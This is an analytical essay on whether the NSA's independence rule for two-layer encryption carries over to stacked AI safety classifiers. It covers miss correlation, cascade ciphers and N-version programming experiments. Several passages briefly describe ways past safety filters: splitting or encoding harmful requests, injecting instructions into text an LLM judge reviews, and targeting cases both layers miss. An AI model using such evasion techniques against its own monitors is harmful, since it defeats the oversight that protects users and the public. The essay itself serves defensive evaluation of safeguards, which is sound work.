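# Does the NSA's two-vendor rule for layered encryption suit layered AI safety classifiers?

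## The NSA rule and the AI safety layers it might be applied to

Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) is a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the protection of the American government's classified networks. It lets government departments, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies protect classified information, up to Top Secret, with commercially available encryption products. Because the NSA does not trust any one of these products alone, customers must use two independent layers of encryption, one inside the other. They normally make the layers independent by buying each from a different manufacturer, so "two-vendor rule" is a fair, though not quite exact, short name for the requirement.

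Makers of AI systems have a similar problem. They can't count on a chatbot, or on an agent that takes actions on a computer, to refuse every harmful request by itself, so they add safety classifiers, which are models that read a prompt, a response or a proposed action and decide whether to block it. Classifiers make mistakes too, so developers often stack several. The NSA's test of independence may not work for these stacks, because two companies selling classifiers may have trained them on the same data or started from the same base model (the pretrained model that a developer fine-tunes into a classifier), and so the classifiers may have the same blind spots. Judging whether the test works here requires knowing what the NSA asks for, which is less than people often suppose in one respect and a good deal more in others.

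### One packet, two tunnels

The NSA set up CSfC because government customers wanted current commercial technology quickly. The NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program*, a web page last modified in February 2013, promised solutions that customers could field in months instead of years. The alternative was equipment developed for the government, which is still used for some needs. The programme is built around design documents called capability packages, which describe architectures without naming products. The customer picks products from an approved list, configures them as the package prescribes and registers the result with the NSA.

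One of these designs links two or more sites over an untrusted network. The NSA approved the first version in August 2012. According to the agency's *Capability Packages* page, the current one is the Multi-Site Connectivity package, version 1.3.0, dated 27 March 2026. It uses two nested encryption tunnels.

Suppose an analyst at one base sends a file to a colleague at another, and the bases are connected only by the public internet. The analyst's network carries classified data unencrypted, so the NSA calls it a red network. The analyst's computer splits the file into packets and sends them to a gateway, the inner encryption component. The gateway encrypts each whole packet, including the addresses of the two computers, and puts the result inside a new packet addressed to its partner gateway at the other base. The data then enter the gray network with one layer of encryption.

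A second gateway, the outer encryption component, then encrypts the whole gray packet again with its own keys and sends it over the internet, which is the black network. Someone tapping the line there can see that two outer gateways are exchanging data, but can see little else. At the far end, the outer gateway removes its layer and passes the packet, which it cannot decrypt further, to the inner gateway. The inner gateway removes the remaining layer and delivers the original packet to the colleague's red network.

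An attacker who discovers a flaw in the outer gateway and undoes its encryption gets only the gray packet, which is still unreadable, and has to find another flaw in the inner gateway. The NSA requires the gateways to be independent because, if both were the same model running the same software, the attacker could use the same flaw to undo both layers of encryption.

Having the same maker is only one way two layers can share a weakness, and the NSA's design addresses several others separately. Administrators manage the outer gateways from the gray side and the inner gateways from the red side. Each layer has its own certificate authority, the service that issues the credentials gateways use to recognise each other. On a laptop or phone, both encryption layers must check who the user is, so an adversary who gets past one login still faces the other. In *Commercial Solutions for Classified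 (CSfC) Threat Prevention*, the NSA also suggests that a customer may want to hire more than one integrator (a contractor who assembles the system), so that no one contractor has had access to every part of it.

### Two ways to prove independence

CSfC no longer always requires two vendors, though people often describe it that way. According to *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, a page by Curtiss-Wright, a defence electronics company that sells into the programme, integrators originally had to choose the two layers from separate vendors, but the NSA later relaxed this rule. Integrators now have two routes.

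The first is manufacturer diversity, which means buying each layer from a different manufacturer. Under the capability packages, a company and its subsidiary count as the same manufacturer. The NSA accepts layers from different manufacturers as independent and requires no further proof of independence from the customer.

The second is implementation independence, where both layers come from one manufacturer and the manufacturer has to make a case. The NSA's *CSfC Components List* contains the terms. The manufacturer must show "sufficient independence in the code base and cryptographic implementations" of its two products, and must do so by documenting their similarities and differences in

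- cryptographic hardware components,
- the software code base, by which the NSA means the operating system,
- the software libraries that perform the cryptography, and
- the development teams.

The two code bases must be "significantly different", which the NSA calls a fundamental requirement. The manufacturer must also document the measures that keep supply-chain risk no greater than it would be with two vendors. The agency then reviews the file and decides whether it is good enough.

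The NSA added the exception by 18 December 2020, and possibly much earlier. A copy of its *Components List* from that date, in the University of North Texas's web archive, contains the exception in the same words as today. The programme page from February 2013 does not mention the exception, but this is only weak evidence that it did not yet exist, because the page does not mention the original requirement either.

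In December 2020 there were three single-manufacturer approvals: two for Cisco, covering mobile access and multi-site connectivity, and one for Samsung, covering stored data. The current list, whose newest entries date from June 2026, has five approved pairs from three companies, all for stored data. Cisco's approvals are gone, and the NSA gives no reason on the list. Although the rule allows a single manufacturer with approval, anyone building the two-tunnel link described above now has to buy from two, as far as the public list shows.

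Curtiss-Wright's approved pair is inside one data storage unit, the DTS1+. One layer encrypts the drive in hardware and the other in software. A single company could easily make a convincing case for this pair, because an encryption circuit and an encryption program need have very little in common. Samsung's pair combines the encryption built into its Galaxy phones and tablets with Knox File Encryption, a separate Samsung product that encrypts individual files. Both run on the same device, so Samsung's case has to rely more on differences in code. The third company, KLC Group, pairs a software product for encrypting drives with a combination of its own login software and a self-encrypting drive. The NSA gives its reasoning for each approval in letters, which readers have to request from the programme office.

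The NSA's current *CSfC Components List* has three Samsung entries, which pair Android 14, 15 and 16 with matching versions of Knox. An earlier copy, with entries up to the spring of 2025, had a pair for Android 13 instead. An approval evidently covers a specific version of each of two products, rather than Samsung or Galaxy phones in general, so the pair needs a new listing when the software version changes. This would matter for AI, where a company can retrain a classifier and deploy the new one under the same name.

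The Components List, as worded, does not require a customer with two manufacturers to show that their products use different cryptographic libraries, even though two companies can build on the same open-source library. A single manufacturer supplying both products does have to disclose which libraries they use. Individual capability packages can add conditions, and the NSA's vetting of each product may catch a shared library. But the two-manufacturer route rests on the presumption that different companies use different code. That presumption is probably decent for gateways and disk drives. Whether it is decent for classifiers depends on how their makers build them.

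Both routes also look at where a product came from and how its maker built it. Neither route's published terms include an experiment in which somebody attacks both layers and counts how often they fail together. Such testing may happen out of public view, since every capability package has a classified risk assessment and the NSA also does its own vulnerability analysis. Still, customers and manufacturers have to supply evidence about origins, not about joint failures.

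### What the second layer is for

The NSA's main reason for the rule is to keep the two encryption tunnels independent, so that nobody can ever get through both by breaking one cryptographic implementation. Its threat paper gives this reason and a parallel one for stored data. An implementation is a particular piece of hardware or software that carries out a cipher. Even if the cipher is sound, a programmer's mistake in generating keys or handling memory can expose the contents.

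In its answers to frequently asked questions, the NSA makes the more modest claim that diversity reduces the likelihood that an attacker can use a single vulnerability to reveal protected information. This claim is surely more accurate, because two manufacturers can make the same mistake or inherit it from a shared supplier, and no purchasing rule can eliminate that chance.

The second reason is supply-chain risk. An adversary who gains access to a vendor, reseller or shipper could tamper with a component on its way to the customer, for instance by inserting a counterfeit part or leaving a back door. With two manufacturers, the adversary has to do this twice. The NSA also requires each component to go through its own supply-chain risk assessment. This is hard, according to the threat paper, because vendors build their products with parts from subcontractors, and it is often difficult to find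 out where a given part originated.

That admission also applies fairly directly to classifiers, whose supply chain includes a base model, training examples, and the people or models that labelled those examples. Buying classifiers from two vendors does not guarantee that any of these differ. The NSA's single-manufacturer exception at least requires the maker to document the earlier parts of its supply chain, which the two-vendor route alone does not.

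### What the rule holds fixed

Independence is only one of the NSA's conditions, and the contribution of the others is easy to overlook. Every component must pass a security evaluation under the Common Criteria, an international standard. Each type of product has a protection profile, a published set of security requirements and test activities, with which the product must comply exactly. An independent laboratory runs the tests. The National Information Assurance Partnership, the American body in charge of these evaluations, assesses the results and issues the certificate. According to the NSA, an evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180.

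The vendor also signs an agreement with the NSA that includes a promise to fix vulnerabilities promptly. Before accepting a product, the agency considers the vendor's record of fixing vulnerabilities, its supply chain and any foreign ownership or control. Acceptance is not permanent. The NSA revises its list of accepted products every two or three weeks, moves old products to an archive, and has customers renew the registration of their systems, usually every year.

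Each layer has already passed, on its own, a test that the NSA considers demanding, so the two-vendor rule doesn't have to turn two weak layers into a strong one. An AI company that adopted the diversity requirement without the certification would leave out the more important part of the scheme.

In all five single-manufacturer pairs on the current list, the same laboratory evaluated both layers. Gossamer did so for Samsung and Curtiss-Wright, and Lightship Security did so for KLC. This does not show that anything went wrong, and a laboratory that has seen both products may be better placed to notice what they share. But a laboratory that tends to overlook some kind of flaw could overlook it in both layers.

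The layers also share something much larger, their cryptography. Both use algorithms from the same approved collection, the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite. The suite, as the NSA describes it in its answers, has one cipher for keeping data confidential, AES with 256-bit keys. It has a few algorithms for signatures and for agreeing on keys, and SHA-384 for hashing (computing a fixed-length fingerprint of a message). A packet in the two-tunnel design is therefore encrypted with AES twice, by two implementations. A mathematical break of AES itself would defeat both layers, regardless of who made them.

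The NSA is aware of this. For example, a large enough quantum computer would break the older key-agreement methods in the suite, and would do so in both layers at once. The agency is responding by changing the suite for everybody, rather than by putting a different family of algorithms in each layer. The key management rules of March 2026 add algorithms from a newer version of the suite as "objective" requirements, which are improvements that are not yet compulsory but may become so. A companion document lets customers use secret keys that both ends share in advance, which a quantum computer does not threaten in the same way.

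The two-vendor rule varies the implementation and keeps the algorithm the same. This makes sense if the algorithm is the most trustworthy part, and public algorithms that cryptographers have attacked for decades are about as trustworthy as anything in computing. Applying the rule to classifiers requires deciding what corresponds to the algorithm. One candidate is the base model, since two vendors are most likely to have that in common. But base models have had far less public scrutiny, and their developers cannot say exactly how they will respond to a new input. Two classifiers built on the same base model therefore share a part that nobody has grounds to treat as fixed and sound.

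### The name "Rule of Two"

The NSA uses the terms "manufacturer diversity" and "independent layers" in the public pages that set out the rule. Others outside the agency call it the "Rule of Two". Wikipedia's article *Multiple encryption* presents it under that name as a data security principle from CSfC that calls for two completely independent layers of cryptography. The layers are not completely independent, because they draw on a common algorithm suite. Meta also has a Rule of Two for AI agents, and the Chromium project has one for browser code, but each of these limits how many of three risky properties one piece of software may combine, and neither concerns vendors.

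### The layers around an AI system

A safeguard stack is a set of safety layers around one AI system, any of which can block. There are five common kinds of layer, which overlap somewhat because the first two are named for where a layer sits and the other three for how it works.

An input filter reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. It is typically a fairly small language model fine-tuned on examples labelled harmful or harmless. It gives the prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the prompt if the score exceeds some threshold. Because the filter judges only the request, a user can get past it by spreading a dangerous question over several innocent-looking messages, or by putting it into a code that the main model can read and the filter cannot.

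An output filter checks what the main model writes, either after the answer is finished or while the model is generating it. In the second case, the filter may stop the model mid-sentence. An output filter has better evidence than the input filter because a recipe for a poison is recognizable even if the user asked for it indirectly. When the main model is an agent, the filter can also check each proposed action, such as a command to delete files, before the system carries it out.

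A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model uses internally to represent each word or word fragment in a prompt. In the simplest version, with the activations written as a vector *h*, the probe computes a weighted sum *w · h + b* and raises an alarm when the result is high enough. Developers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by running the language model on labelled harmful and harmless texts and fitting the probe to the resulting activations. A probe needs very little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. However, this also makes the probe dependent on that model, and it has little to detect if the model does not represent a request as unusual.

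An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model instructed in plain language to decide whether something is safe. The developer can change its policy by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. It is slower and more expensive than a small filter, and it is vulnerable because it may follow instructions contained in the text it reviews.

A rule layer consists of patterns written by hand, such as a list of forbidden terms, a template that matches credit card numbers, or a ban on certain commands. It is predictable and easy to inspect, but it misses nearly anything its author did not think of, including a simple paraphrase. Because it has no learned model, it cannot inherit a flaw from training data, which removes one way it could share a flaw with other layers.

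The main model's training to refuse harmful requests works as one more layer underneath all of these, though nobody installs it separately.

Manufacturer diversity in the NSA's rule translates directly to AI safety layers, with the input filter coming from one company and the output filter from another. Implementation independence needs more interpretation. A company that wanted to use two of its own classifiers would presumably have to document their base models, training data, label sources and development teams, and show that these differ significantly. A buyer would learn a lot from this documentation.

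The two gateways in the NSA's design do the same job on the same data, so their manufacturer is one of the few important ways they can differ. AI safety layers can also differ in what they examine. For example, one system might use two input filters from rival companies that both read the same prompt, while another uses an input filter and a hand-written rule layer for actions, both from one company. Under manufacturer diversity, the rivals' filters automatically count as independent, while the single company has to make a case for its layers. Yet the single company's layers could easily be less likely to fail together. The NSA's exception allows the company to argue this, though the nickname "two-vendor rule" tends to obscure that option.

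### Misses and false refusals

A miss is a harmful case that a layer lets through. A joint miss is a harmful case that every layer lets through, so only joint misses reach the outside world. A false refusal is a harmless request that the system blocks or refuses.

Suppose a stack of two filters, A and B, is tested on 20 harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, and either filter can block a prompt. A misses harmful prompts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and B misses 3, 4, 5 and 6, so each filter alone has a miss rate of 20 per cent. Both filters miss only prompts 3 and 4, which makes the joint miss rate 10 per cent. A wrongly blocks one harmless prompt and B wrongly blocks two different ones, so the stack wrongly blocks all three. Adding B to A therefore halves the misses but triples the false refusals.

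That second effect has no close counterpart in CSfC. Another encryption layer costs money and slows traffic somewhat, but in normal operation it does not block legitimate traffic, whereas another classifier nearly always blocks a few more legitimate users. A developer can reduce this by raising the threshold at which each filter blocks, but then each filter misses more of what it should catch. Developers therefore cannot keep adding classifiers indefinitely, and each one has to improve safety enough to justify the legitimate use it blocks.

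Classifiers also fail differently from encryption products. An encryption product that works properly protects every packet until an attacker finds a flaw in it, but a classifier lets some harmful cases through every day even when it works properly.

In the example, B's value depends on which prompts it misses. If B had missed prompts 5, 6, 7 and 8, the stack would have caught every harmful prompt. If it had missed 1, 2, 3 and 4, as A did, the developer would have paid for a second filter and accepted its false refusals without stopping any more harmful prompts. B's miss rate is 20 per cent in all three cases, so a buyer who knows only the two filters' miss rates and manufacturers cannot tell which stack they are getting.

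## What probability theory says about two layers failing together

People usually justify stacked safety layers by multiplying their miss rates. If one filter misses 10 per cent of harmful prompts and another also misses 10 per cent, the two together should miss only 1 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general argument that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets through is the product of their miss rates. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if that assumption does. Filters A and B in the example above each missed 20 per cent of harmful prompts. If they had failed independently, they would have missed 4 per cent together, but they missed 10 per cent.

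### An exact formula for joint misses

When two layers judge the same cases, the share of harmful cases that both miss is exactly

P = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' individual miss rates, and their product is the rate at which both would miss if their misses were independent. The error correlation φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of numbers, one per layer, with a 1 for each case the layer misses and a 0 for each case it catches. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated, positive if they coincide more often than they would by chance, and negative if they coincide less often. Multiplying φ by the square root, which is the product of the two columns' standard deviations, converts it into a share of cases.

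The square root is 0.16 for A and B, so φ is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.38. It would have been 1 if B had missed exactly the prompts that A missed, and −0.25 if B had missed four prompts that A caught. The formula follows from the definition of correlation and holds for any two layers, so it cannot explain why φ is high or low in a given stack.

The layers' separate miss rates, p₁ and p₂, also put only loose limits on how often both layers miss together. The joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) derives the lower limit for pairs of classifiers, which is p₁ + p₂ − 1, or zero if that is negative. Two layers that each miss 10 per cent could therefore jointly miss anywhere from zero to 10 per cent.

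A second layer can still help when φ is positive. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that it reduces misses whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. If two layers each miss 10 per cent and φ is 0.5, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent. The second layer removes nearly half of the first layer's misses, which may well be worth paying for, but multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted a reduction of nine-tenths.

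*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) expresses this shortfall in multiplication-equivalent layers, the number of fully independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. The formula is ln P / ln g, where P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. In the example just given, the two layers are equivalent to 1.26 independent layers.

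Both measures can mislead when one layer is much better than the other. If one misses 5 per cent and the other 20 per cent, φ cannot exceed 0.46, even if the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing. A φ of 0.4 would look moderate but be close to complete dependence. The count of equivalent layers is too high when the weaker layer adds nothing, at 1.3 instead of 1. Yang therefore reports each figure beside the value it would take under complete dependence.

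### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Even if the people who built the two layers had nothing to do with each other, φ will not be zero except in one unlikely situation. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, for programs that separate teams develop to the same specification. The proof works equally well for classifiers.

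Developers could build many different layers for the same task. The difficulty of a harmful case x, written θ(x), is the share of these possible layers that would miss it. Suppose two layers are picked at random, with neither choice affecting the other, which is about as strict a meaning of "separately built" as anyone could ask for. Each layer misses x with probability θ(x), and both miss it with probability θ(x)², so the layers are independent on any one case.

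But nobody knows which case will come next, so the joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all the cases. By the definition of variance,

P = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result of multiplying the two layers' miss rates, because the average of θ is the miss rate of a typical layer. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally difficult. If some cases are harder than others, separately built layers fail together more often than multiplying their miss rates predicts.

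Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is picked at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The coins do not influence each other, but seeing one land tails makes it a little more likely that the second condition applies.

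Harmful prompts are likely to vary much more in difficulty. Suppose 90 per cent of them are plain requests that each layer misses 1 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent are well-disguised requests that each layer misses 60 per cent of the time.

- Each layer misses 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, which is 6.9 per cent.
- Multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.069², which is 0.48 per cent.
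- The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6², which is 3.6 per cent.

The true rate at which both layers miss is more than seven times the prediction, even though the vendors copied nothing from each other. When one layer misses a case, there is an 87 per cent chance that the case is hard, so the other layer also misses it about 52 per cent of the time. This makes φ about 0.49, and the two layers are equivalent to about 1.24 independent layers.

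Adding more layers reduces misses only slowly. Nearly all the remaining misses are hard cases, and each further layer still misses 60 per cent of those, so three layers let through 2.2 per cent and four let through 1.3 per cent. It takes six layers to reach the rate that multiplication predicted for two. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar gap in an illustration where programs vote on the answer and each fails on average on two in 10,000 inputs. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took five programs under the independence model and seventeen under theirs.

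Voting might also appeal to an AI developer, because a stack that blocks only when two of three layers object will refuse fewer harmless requests. In the worked example, though, such a stack misses 6.5 per cent of harmful cases, only slightly fewer than the 6.9 per cent a single layer misses. Most layers get the hard cases wrong, so a majority of three is wrong on them slightly more often than one layer is.

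The difficulty θ depends on who builds the layers and how, as well as on the prompt. In their review of this field, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress that a different development process would give a different θ. If all vendors fine-tuned the same base model on the same examples, their classifiers would mostly agree, and θ would be close to 0 or close to 1 for each case. In the extreme, every classifier would miss the same 6.9 per cent of cases, and adding a second one would catch none of them. Shared origins make the correlation worse, but even vendors with nothing in common cannot be expected to supply independent layers.

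The same model shows that vendors can improve their products without improving the stack. If every vendor eliminated its misses on the plain requests, each layer's miss rate would fall from 6.9 to 6.0 per cent, but the joint rate would stay at 3.6 per cent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a more general trade-off, in which testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. Classifier makers who all tune against the same public benchmark could easily have this problem.

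Estimating θ for a single case would take a large number of separately built layers. The model's result is also an average over all the pairs someone might have bought, so a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the degree of dependence between versions has to be measured rather than assumed. This is sensible, since the theorem rules out the assumption of independence that most people start with.

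### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both layers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let each layer come from its own method of development. A case then has two difficulties, θ_A for layers built by method A and θ_B for layers built by method B, and the joint miss rate becomes

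P = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two layers fail together less often than independent layers would.

In the worked example, the two layers could instead have different hard tenths, with no overlap. One might do badly on coded text, for example, and the other on long role-play. Each still misses 6.9 per cent of harmful cases overall. For the 80 per cent of harmful cases that are easy for both layers, the joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.01. The other 20 per cent are hard for exactly one layer, and both layers miss 0.6 × 0.01 of those. The overall joint miss rate is therefore 0.13 per cent, which is well below the 0.48 per cent found by multiplying the layers' overall miss rates and about what two and a half independent layers would achieve.

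Two layers fail together less often than independent layers only if their hard cases overlap less than they would by chance. If just one-tenth of each layer's hard cases are also hard for the other, the advantage disappears and the joint failure rate returns to 0.48 per cent. If half are, it rises to 1.9 per cent.

Littlewood and colleagues wrote that negative correlation might be little more than a mathematical curiosity, and that they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They thought it safe to conclude only that different methods will nearly always differ somewhat in what they find difficult, and that this makes joint failures less likely than they would be with equally reliable layers drawn from one method.

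A buyer has to weigh the quality of each layer against the diversity of the pair. Two layers that each miss 12 per cent, with unrelated misses, let through 1.4 per cent together. The first pair in the worked example let through 3.6 per cent, although each layer missed only 6.9 per cent alone. But a second layer can be different from the first and so inaccurate that a near-copy of the first would have been a better purchase. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make this point about intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for attacks, where the two highest-ranked detectors are not necessarily the best pair.

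Littlewood and Strigini also distinguish between ways of pursuing diversity. "Separation" means keeping development teams apart so that one team's misunderstandings do not reach the other. The NSA's two-vendor rule is a form of separation. At best, separation would make the layers fail independently, but Eckhardt and Lee showed that it will not achieve this. "Forced diversity" means requiring the layers to use different methods. "Tailored diversity" means finding out what tends to get past one layer and choosing the other to be strong against it.

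Under this theory, two vendors who fine-tune similar models on similar data are using one method, while a single company that combines a learned classifier with a rule layer is using two. The NSA's implementation independence route is at least based on how the products differ, but differences in construction help only to the extent that they change which cases are hard, and it is not obvious which differences do. Nearly thirty years after Eckhardt and Lee, Salako and Strigini (2013) wrote in *When does "diversity" in development reduce common failures?* that it was still an open question which practices are most effective.

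### What a second cipher guarantees

Cryptographers have their own theory of layering, which concerns ciphers rather than the products that run them. A cascade encrypts a message with one cipher and then encrypts the result with another, using separate keys. Even and Goldreich (1985) proved that a cascade is at least as strong as each of its ciphers.

In the proof, somebody has a procedure for breaking the cascade and wants to break the second cipher alone. They can put the first cipher in front of it, with a key they choose, and run the procedure on the resulting cascade. So breaking the cascade cannot be easier than breaking the second cipher, and a parallel argument covers the first.

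Maurer and Massey (1993), in *Cascade Ciphers*, found that this tacitly assumes the attacker cannot exploit knowledge of which messages are likely. Their counterexample uses an alphabet of four letters, A to D, and a sender who only ever sends A or B. The first cipher turns A into C and B into D whatever its key, so it hides nothing from someone who knows the sender uses only those two letters. The second cipher turns A into C or D depending on its key, and B into the other one, which hides the message perfectly. It also turns C into A and D into B, whatever its key. Applying the first cipher and then the second therefore returns the original message, so adding the first cipher removes the protection the second gave on its own.

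Maurer and Massey proved that a cascade is still at least as hard to break as the cipher applied first, even when the attacker knows the message statistics. Their proof assumes the attacker has all the later keys. Since those keys are independent of the first key, the attacker could have generated similar ones anyway, so having them doesn't make the first cipher easier to break. The proof requires independent keys. Some ciphers add a stream of key bits to the message, and applying such a cipher twice with the same key removes the encryption. With independent keys, a cascade of these additive ciphers is at least as strong as its strongest cipher, because the ciphers give the same result in any order and each can therefore be treated as the first.

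In the NSA's two-tunnel design the inner gateway encrypts first, so a bad outer cipher cannot make the data easier to read than it would be with the inner cipher alone. The theorem does not guarantee that the second layer adds any strength. Even and Goldreich conjectured that a cascade's strength grows exponentially with the number of stages, and explained why they had lost hope of proving it.

A stack of classifiers has a comparable guarantee, and in one respect a better one. If any layer can block, a harmful case gets through only when every layer misses it, so the stack catches at least as much harm as its best layer, whatever the order. This holds provided that the developer does not loosen the existing layer to offset the new one's false refusals, and that the new layer does not alter what the others read. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that some safeguards do alter it, for instance by changing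 characters in the prompt before passing it on. For both ciphers and classifiers, theory supports the claim that a second layer does no harm, but it does not support multiplying the layers' failure probabilities together.

### Where encryption and classification part ways

An attacker can break the NSA's two tunnels one at a time, so any flaw in the outer gateway can be combined with any flaw in the inner one. When two classifiers read the same prompt, one text has to get past both. This can help the defence, since a disguise that works on one classifier may do nothing against the other, or even make the other more likely to flag the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of a prompt fluent enough to pass a filter for improbable text, whose fluency doesn't help it get past a classifier that judges meaning. But if both classifiers judge meaning in much the same way, the same disguise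 defeats both at once.

The source of difficulty differs too. A sound encryption product hides a shopping list and a war plan equally well, so no packet is harder to protect than another. In encryption, the difficulty Eckhardt and Lee describe is in the programming. Some parts of a protocol are easy to get wrong, and two manufacturers may both get them wrong. For classifiers, some prompts are harder to judge than others, and that difficulty affects every layer that reads them.

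Encryption failures are also rare, which limits the evidence anyone can collect about them. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that to be 99 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, with the same confidence, the tester needs about 46,000. An exploitable flaw in a gateway may never show up in ordinary traffic, however much the tester sends. The NSA could hardly count joint failures, so it is reasonable for it to ask where products came from instead.

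The two-vendor rule is a substitute for measuring how often two layers fail together, which a buyer of classifiers can do directly. If the buyer runs two classifiers on 1,000 labelled harmful prompts, both should miss about 36 of them, going by the worked example, compared with about 5 if the layers were independent. That difference is easy to detect. Collecting prompts that resemble what the classifiers will face in use is harder than running the test, but much more manageable than waiting for two encryption gateways to fail together.

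Finally, classifiers' false refusals add up, as they did for A and B. Two layers that each refuse 1 per cent of harmless requests refuse up to 2 per cent together. The total is 1.99 per cent if their mistakes are independent, and stays at 1 per cent only if they refuse exactly the same requests. Ideally, the layers would make different mistakes about harmful prompts and the same mistakes about harmless ones, but that combination is hard to achieve.

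The number of legitimate requests a second layer refuses for each harmful one it stops depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a million requests arrive. The second layer in the original worked example reduces misses from 69 to 36, stopping 33 more harmful requests. At a false-refusal rate of 1 per cent, it may also refuse nearly 10,000 more legitimate ones, which is still worthwhile for some dangers.

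### When an attacker chooses the cases

All the joint miss rates so far are averages over some mix of harmful cases. Littlewood and Strigini apply the Littlewood–Miller equation to pairs of intrusion detectors. They argue that probability still applies when an attacker acts deliberately, because the defender does not know what will come next. But they note that attackers control the mix, and that once attackers discover a weakness, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it.

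In each row of the worked example below, both layers miss 6.9 per cent of the average mix. The last column gives the joint miss rate when the attacker sends only the kind of case the pair handles worst.

| Hard cases of the two layers | φ on the average mix | Joint misses, average mix | Joint misses, attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.49 | 3.6% | 36% |
| Overlap as much as chance predicts | 0 | 0.48% | 36% |
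| No overlap | −0.05 | 0.13% | 0.6% |

In the middle row, the layers are exactly independent on the average mix, so a tester would find no correlation and could multiply their miss rates to get the right joint miss rate. But 1 per cent of cases are hard for both layers, and an attacker who finds them gets more than a third of their prompts through. A φ of zero on ordinary test prompts therefore does not rule out this attack.

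Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each detector separately for each type of attack. These measurements limit the pair's miss rate even if φ is unknown, because the pair can miss no more of any type than the better layer misses. In the no-overlap row, for every type of case, at least one layer has a miss rate of 1 per cent, so the pair misses at most 1 per cent whatever mix of these types the attacker sends. With only the overall miss rates, the lowest limit that could be guaranteed is 6.9 per cent, and only for the average mix.

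The limit covers changes in the mix of request types, but not an attacker's choice of requests within a type. For example, two layers may each miss 1 per cent of coded requests. If they miss the same ones, an attacker who can try many wordings needs to find only one that gets past both layers, and can then reuse it.

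## Experiments and field data on software built by different teams

Theory predicts that separately built layers will fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, but only experiments can show how much more often. Software engineers began running such experiments decades ago because they hoped, much as the NSA does, that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions on every input and accepts the majority's answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, the correct versions will nearly always outvote the wrong ones.

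The programs in the programming experiments resemble encryption gateways, since each input has one correct output and a competent version gets nearly all of them right. These experiments are therefore the better guide to the NSA's rule as used for encryption. Antivirus engines are closer to safety classifiers because they judge whether a file is malicious and routinely get some files wrong, so the antivirus data are more relevant to AI.

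### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program took up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a given circle, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 results, most of them intermediate, and counted as a failure if any result was wrong.

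The students knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions not to discuss the work with each other, though they could consult any books. After debugging, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random cases, so that this test would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests.

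The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times, on just under 1 per cent of inputs. The programs averaged about 700 failures per million inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested whether the programs failed independently by comparing the number of inputs on which two or more failed with the number expected by chance. If failures are independent and program *i* fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Subtracting both this and the chance that exactly one fails from 1 gives the chance that at least two fail. At the observed failure rates, that is about 126 of the million inputs. In fact, two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of those. The excess is about 100 standard deviations,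 and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the code, and about half involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision their programs used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles that such points can form. That mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, the first did too. Shared weaknesses in geometry and numerical analysis were enough to cause these overlaps without any copying.

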